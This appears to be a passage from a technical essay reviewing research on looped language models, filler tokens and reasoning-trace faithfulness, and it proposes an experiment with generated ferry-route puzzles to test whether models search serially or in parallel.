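*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) applied the deep thinking design to Huginn, a language model with 3.5 billion parameters. Two layers encode the text, a block of four layers repeats, and two more layers produce the next token. With 32 loops, the text passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. The block starts from a random state and, like the maze networks with recall, receives the encoded input at every loop. During training, the number of loops varied at random around an average of 32.

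| Benchmark | 1 loop | 32 loops |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school math problems) | 0% | 34.8% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 24.1% | 38.2% |
| SciQ (recall of science facts) | 47.1% | 93.5% |

Extra loops raised the score on SciQ, which Geiping and colleagues describe as requiring straightforward recall, by even more percentage points than the score on GSM8K. A model can evidently need many loops just to retrieve a fact, so the GSM8K gain is weaker evidence that the model uses its loops to reason than it first appears. The model was also almost never trained with only one loop, so its one-loop score is closer to that of a network with most of its layers missing than to that of a complete network given less computation.

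The point at which the gains stop is more informative. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, the model was close to its best score after eight loops, while its score on GSM8K kept improving with more. On ARC-Challenge, accuracy leveled off after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt contained only the question, after about 20 with one worked example, and after 32 with 25 to 50 examples. The questions were the same, so the number of useful loops depends on how much text is in the prompt as well as on how hard the question is.

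The researchers also tried stopping the loop once the model's predictions had almost stopped changing. On average, the model ran 3.5 more loops on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics. The number of loops before stopping is therefore a poor measure of how many reasoning steps a question requires.

A looped model may not learn to use its loops. In one failed training run, the network learned to ignore the state it received from the previous loop, and it predicted text equally well with one loop or 32. For the successful run, Geiping and colleagues trained a comparison model that passed through the block only once. After 180 billion tokens of training, the looped model solved 9.0% of GSM8K problems and the comparison model solved 1.8%. Repetition was therefore useful, but the looped model also used far more computation per token.

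Geiping and colleagues hoped that loops would let a model explore several directions at once. When they plotted the model's internal state, it settled at a fixed point for many tokens, followed an orbit for others, and occasionally drifted in one direction. In a question about a three-egg omelette, the state for the token "3" orbited. They did not test whether different points on an orbit correspond to different candidate answers. In the maze networks, the state also alternated between points, but the answer stayed the same.

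### What the added loops compute

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, studied Huginn and three other looped models. In ordinary language models, early layers tend to mix information from different tokens, middle layers form representations useful for many tasks, and late layers refine the next-token prediction. In most of the looped models, each loop went through a similar sequence. Ouro, for example, has no separate output layers, so in each later loop the early layers partly undo the previous loop's preparation for predicting the next token, and the late layers redo it.

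In every model except Ouro, the state after each layer approached its own fixed point. The block then repeated the same cycle of states on every loop, with nearly the same attention patterns. A search that kept proposing new candidates would need the state to keep changing, so these models probably don't search once they have settled, though they could still search before that. In Huginn, the usefulness of the representations for answering multiple-choice questions increased over about ten loops, then leveled off.

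*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska et al., 2026) examined the most likely next token after each loop in eight models. In six of them, 76–89% of the tokens in the model's answers already had their final value after one loop. In LoopUS, 96% did after two loops. Only Huginn's tokens settled gradually, with 33% final after one loop and 90% after 8 to 11 loops.

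This leaves little room for a long search on a typical token, but the average may not reflect the tokens that determine whether a solution is correct. Much of a written solution consists of predictable words and copied numbers. If 90 of 100 tokens are easy, a model could search on the other ten and still settle 90% of its tokens in one loop. Measuring only the tokens where the solution could go wrong would be more useful.

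Olszowiec and colleagues compared competition math problems at five levels of difficulty. Between the easiest and hardest levels, the average number of times the leading token changed rose or fell by less than 0.08. But when Popescu and colleagues tested their small looped transformers on modular arithmetic, the networks stayed uncertain for more loops on expressions with more operations than any in training. The form of the answer may explain the difference. The small networks had to produce the result immediately, so they had to do all the work in the loops. The language models could write out the steps of a solution, so a harder problem might require more text without making each token harder to predict.

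### When added loops do harm

Ouro was trained with exactly four loops. When Olszowiec and colleagues ran its 1.4-billion-parameter version with six, its accuracy in predicting the next token of a prompt fell from a peak of 60.5% to 58.0%. Huginn's accuracy rose from 45.4% to 62.0% over 16 loops, mostly in the first ten, and did not decline. These figures measure how well the models predict the text of a question and don't show how well they solve it.

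Blayney and colleagues tested whether stability explains such differences. In a small looped model, they replaced the part that carries the state from one loop to the next with a single number ρ:

new state = ρ × old state + contribution from the text and the layers.

If we ignore the layers' contribution, errors in the state fade when ρ is below 1, as in the constrained networks of Bear and colleagues, and persist when ρ is 1. The researchers compared several values of ρ in models trained with an average of eight loops and a maximum of 16. When run for more than 16 loops, the model with ρ = 0.25 continued to predict text well, and the one with ρ = 1 got worse. Here the result of the extra-computation test depended on a choice about stability that has no obvious connection with search.

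The benefit of a loop also varies from token to token. In *Improving Test-Time Scaling with Adaptive Looped Transformers*, You, Fu and colleagues (2026) converted a non-looped model with 1.7 billion parameters to the Ouro and Huginn designs. In the Ouro version, a second loop made the prediction clearly worse for 21.7% of tokens and hardly changed it for 52.3%, so it helped about a quarter. In the Huginn version, two extra loops improved the prediction for about half the tokens and worsened it for 15.9%.

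You and colleagues then compared the models using equal amounts of computation. Two loops per token take roughly twice as much computation as one, so a non-looped model can write about twice as much reasoning with the same amount. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, each doubling of computation raised accuracy by 1.79 percentage points in the non-looped model and by 2.12 to 2.27 points in the looped ones. But the looped models started from lower accuracy and remained less accurate at every level of computation where the ranges overlapped.

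The researchers' model, TaH2, has a small component that determines after each loop whether a token gets another one. It was trained on whether another loop improved the prediction. TaH2 gained 2.74 points per doubling and outperformed the non-looped model's best accuracy by about 3.4 points with the same compute. Its advantage also grew from 2.8 points with at most two loops to 3.9 with at most eight. This is good evidence that some tokens benefit from more serial computation, although the researchers did not examine what the model uses that computation for.

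An extra-computation test measures what one trained network does with more computation. It is easy to confuse with a comparison of models trained with different numbers of loops. *LoopCoder-v2* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions of a seven-billion-parameter coding model, trained with one to four loops. They scored 43.0%, 64.4%, 27.6% and 22.4%, respectively, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Each version ran with the number of loops it had in training, so the comparison only shows which design trained best.

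The decline after two loops may also be specific to this design. To run the loops in parallel, the model gives each token the previous loop's state from the token before it instead of the token's own state. The researchers found that this mismatch stayed about the same size at every loop while the useful changes shrank. A model that runs its loops one after another would not have this mismatch.

### Separating the text from the computation

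Written reasoning gives a model intermediate results to read, but it also gives the model more computation because there are more tokens to process. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) separated these two effects by replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler tokens, such as dots. They trained small transformers on tasks including a version of 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three items in a list add up to zero. The transformers could solve hard instances with the dots but not when they had to answer immediately.

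The dots contain no information about the problem, so any intermediate results must have been in the activations. A list of 12 numbers has 220 possible triples, and the extra positions give the network more places to check them in parallel. That could be a search by the definition used here, even though the text doesn't show it. But the dots do not allow a longer chain of dependent steps, because each dot is the same whatever the network computed before it. They would help much less with a calculation in which every step needs the previous result.

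Pfau and colleagues also found that transformers had difficulty learning to use filler tokens such as dots, and needed training data designed for the purpose. A language model that gains nothing from a row of dots may therefore just not have learned to use them, so this result doesn't show that the model needs the content of the text. A gain from dots would show that the content isn't needed.

*Beyond Semantics* (Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) tested text that looks like search. The researchers trained transformers from scratch to solve mazes, using examples that contained a record of the steps taken by A*, followed by the solution. These transformers often gave correct solutions after writing records with invalid steps. The researchers then trained other transformers on examples in which the record came from a different maze. These did about as well as the ones trained on correct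 records, and in some tests they generalized better to unfamiliar kinds of maze.

If the transformers had found their routes by carrying out the search they wrote down, records from the wrong maze should have hurt their performance badly. The written steps may instead have worked somewhat like filler, or training on them may have improved the network in some other way. The result shows that a text in which a model lists options, rejects some and settles on one is weak evidence that the answer came from that process. Because these were small models trained on one task, it doesn't establish that large models ignore what they write.

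Both the amount of computation and the content of the text can matter. Yang, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned their two-loop coding model to write reasoning before its answer, and its score on a set of programming problems rose from 35.4% to 62.3%. The fine-tuning changed the model's weights as well as the length of its answers, so a proper control would be a third version trained to write the same amount of uninformative text.

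### Whether longer reasoning explores more

In *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) examined the written reasoning of language models on problems with many possible paths. They found invalid steps, repeated exploration of the same options and conclusions that did not follow from the preceding steps. They argue that the models wander through the possibilities instead of covering them systematically, and that this can go unnoticed on small problems.

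Suppose a model solves a problem only if it considers the right option at every fork, and it misses that option 10% of the time at each one. It would solve 0.9³ ≈ 73% of problems with three forks, but only 12% of problems with 20. Generating more text would help if the model used it to try options it had missed, but not if it repeated the ones it had already tried.

Unsystematic exploration can still be search. A person who tries keys at random, sometimes repeating one, is still generating and testing candidates, though inefficiently. The findings of Lu and colleagues are therefore better evidence against a reliable search procedure than against any search at all. A model that explores unsystematically in its text might also do something more orderly in its activations, as the experiments with corrupted records suggest.

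Longer reasoning can also make answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which accuracy fell as models reasoned for longer. Some were trivial counting questions with irrelevant details. One mentions an apple and an orange, adds a probability that they are of particular varieties, and asks how many fruits there are. With more reasoning, some models were more likely to work the probability into the answer. In a prediction task, longer reasoning led some models to rely on misleading patterns in the data instead of sensible assumptions.

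This decline resembles overthinking in recurrent networks, but the cause is probably different. In these tasks, the extra text gave the models more chances to introduce something irrelevant and then treat it as part of the problem. A search with a sound evaluation step should reject a candidate that relies on irrelevant material, so the decline is some evidence that the models evaluated candidates poorly on these questions.

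Comparing long and short answers from the same model can be misleading, because models tend to write more on harder problems. If a model writes 500 tokens on problems it solves 90% of the time and 5,000 on problems it solves 30% of the time, length and accuracy will be negatively related even if every extra token helps. An experimenter has to set the length, or compare several attempts at the same problem.

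### Scaling up puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, reports the best-known extrapolation test of reasoning models. It compares models that write long reasoning with similar models that don't, using four puzzles of adjustable size. One is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. On small puzzles, the models without long reasoning did as well or better. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size both kinds of model failed completely. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had room to write more.

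The Tower of Hanoi is mainly a test of accurate execution. A known rule determines every move, so the player never has to compare alternatives, but the shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, it will complete 8 disks (255 moves) in 77% of attempts, 10 disks in 36% and 12 disks in 2%. Accuracy would seem to collapse even though the model applied the rule equally well at every size.

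Alex Lawsen (2025) raised two other objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that credited the model Claude Opus as an author. First, solutions to the largest Hanoi puzzles were too long for the models' output limits, and models could write a short program that produced the moves for 15 disks. Second, the scoring marked models wrong for not solving impossible instances of River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of people cross a river under restrictions on who may be left together. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people.

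The output limit explains only part of the Hanoi result. If each move takes about ten tokens, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the 4,095 moves of 12 disks but not for the 8,191 moves of 13. Some models failed with well under 13 disks. Writing a program is also a different task from listing the moves. The standard Hanoi program appears in many textbooks, so a model could recall it without being able to follow it for a thousand moves.

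*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, repeated both experiments with changes. Models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks when they worked through it in stages, which avoided the output limit. But on solvable River Crossing puzzles, they succeeded with more than 100 pairs. So the objection about unsolvable puzzles was right, but the one about output limits was only partly right.

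Newer models have replaced all of those in the 2025 experiments, so the puzzle sizes at which the older models failed do not predict where current ones will fail. The measurement problems still apply. A new model might solve the 15-disk puzzle because it makes fewer errors per move, has a larger output limit or runs a program, and none of these would show that it searches.

### What counts as harder than the training data

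Researchers who train a maze network on 9×9 grids know that a 59×59 grid is larger than any in its training data. People outside the company usually cannot tell whether a test puzzle is larger than any in a commercial language model's training data, because developers rarely publish the training text. That text may contain the test puzzle, a solution to a larger one or a general description of the method. Later stages of training may also have included millions of generated puzzles.

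Shojaee and colleagues found that one model solved Hanoi puzzles that needed 31 moves but failed River Crossing puzzles that needed 11. They suggested that larger River Crossing examples are rare on the web, so the model may have seen few of them in training. If so, the number of moves was a poor measure of how far each puzzle was from the training data. But River Crossing also requires more checking of constraints, which could also explain the failures, and it is hard to separate the two explanations without access to the training text.

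Access to the training data helps, but doesn't settle the question. Geiping and colleagues released all of the training data for Huginn, so anyone can search it for copies of a test question. Searching hundreds of billions of tokens for every puzzle with the same structure but different names is much harder.

Randomly generated puzzles solve part of this problem. If the number of possible puzzles is huge, an exact copy is very unlikely to be in the training data. Popescu and colleagues generated their training, validation and test sets from different random seeds, but that alone would not prevent the sets from sharing short expressions. With three possible operators and numbers from 0 to 22, there are only 3 × 23² = 1,587 expressions with one operation, so large sets would inevitably share many of them. With ten operations, there are more than 10¹⁹ expressions.

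A new random puzzle rules out recall of its answer, but the model may still have trained on larger puzzles of the same kind. An experimenter can make this less likely by inventing a rule, such as a Tower of Hanoi in which every third move must involve the smallest disk, and using a program to check that solutions exist. It is more reliable to train a model from scratch, or to fine-tune one on a known range of sizes and treat its earlier exposure as unknown. Otherwise, the experimenter can measure how performance changes with size, but can't claim that the larger puzzles exceed the size of any in training.

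### A procedure with generated ferry routes

An experimenter could generate puzzles about islands connected by one-way ferries. The prompt lists the ferries in random order, uses invented names for the islands, and asks which island to go to first to get from the start to the goal. Every puzzle has 15 chains of eight ferries. In the four-route version, four chains leave the start and four arrive at the goal, but only one does both. The other eight chains are connected to neither. In the eight-route version, eight chains leave the start and eight arrive at the goal, but only one does both.

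Both versions list 120 ferries and have a solution eight ferries long, so they differ mainly in the number of alternatives. The extra chains that arrive at the goal are meant to stop the model from working backward from it without having to choose between chains, as the small transformer of Brinkmann and colleagues did on trees. A method that follows one route at a time from the start tries 1.5 wrong routes on average in the four-route version and 3.5 in the eight-route version, so it follows an average of 20 ferries in the first and 36 in the second. A method that follows every route at once needs eight rounds in both.

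The experiment could then proceed as follows:

1. Generate several hundred puzzles of each version after choosing the model, and check by program that each has exactly one answer. Add versions with chains of four and 16 ferries, and pad the shorter lists with unconnected chains so that all prompts are equally long.
2. Keep the model, the instructions and the form of the answer the same. Asking for only one island avoids output limits and stops the model from working out the route as it writes the answer.
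3. Change one kind of computation at a time. For a looped model, use 4, 8, 16 and 32 loops with no written reasoning. For written reasoning, set limits of 0, 250, 1,000 and 4,000 tokens with the number of loops fixed.
4. At each length, compare the model's own reasoning with the same number of dots and with reasoning it wrote for a different puzzle. Where possible, also fine-tune separate copies of the model on each kind of text, because an untrained model may not be able to use dots.
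5. Test sampling separately, and report the accuracy of one answer, a majority vote and a program that accepts only the correct answer.

Guessing succeeds more often with four routes than with eight. If a is the model's accuracy and k is the number of routes, then

(a − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. An accuracy of 55% with four routes and 47.5% with eight both give 0.4. The correction matters most for sampling, because ten random guesses and a perfect checker would solve 94% of the four-route puzzles.

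The most useful comparison is between the amounts of computation the model needs to reach the same adjusted score with four routes and with eight. If it needs nearly twice as much with eight, it may be trying routes one after another. If it needs the same amount, it could be exploring them in parallel or spreading a signal from both ends without comparing anything. If longer chains increase the computation needed but extra routes do not, the model needs more serial steps, which fits both parallel exploration and signal spreading.

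A second set of puzzles could require the model to compare two routes of equal length to the goal. Each ferry has a fare, and the model has to choose the cheaper route. The generator should balance the fares so that the first, last and highest fares don't individually predict which route is cheaper. A method that follows one route and stops at the goal would be right half the time.

If the model writes down the totals for both routes, the experimenter can test whether it uses them. If the totals are 41 and 46, the experimenter changes 41 to 51, removes everything after the totals, and lets the model continue. If the model chooses the other route much more often than after a change from 41 to 43, the comparison depends on the text. If its choice stays the same, it may have compared the routes in its activations before it wrote the totals, or it may have chosen one without comparing them.
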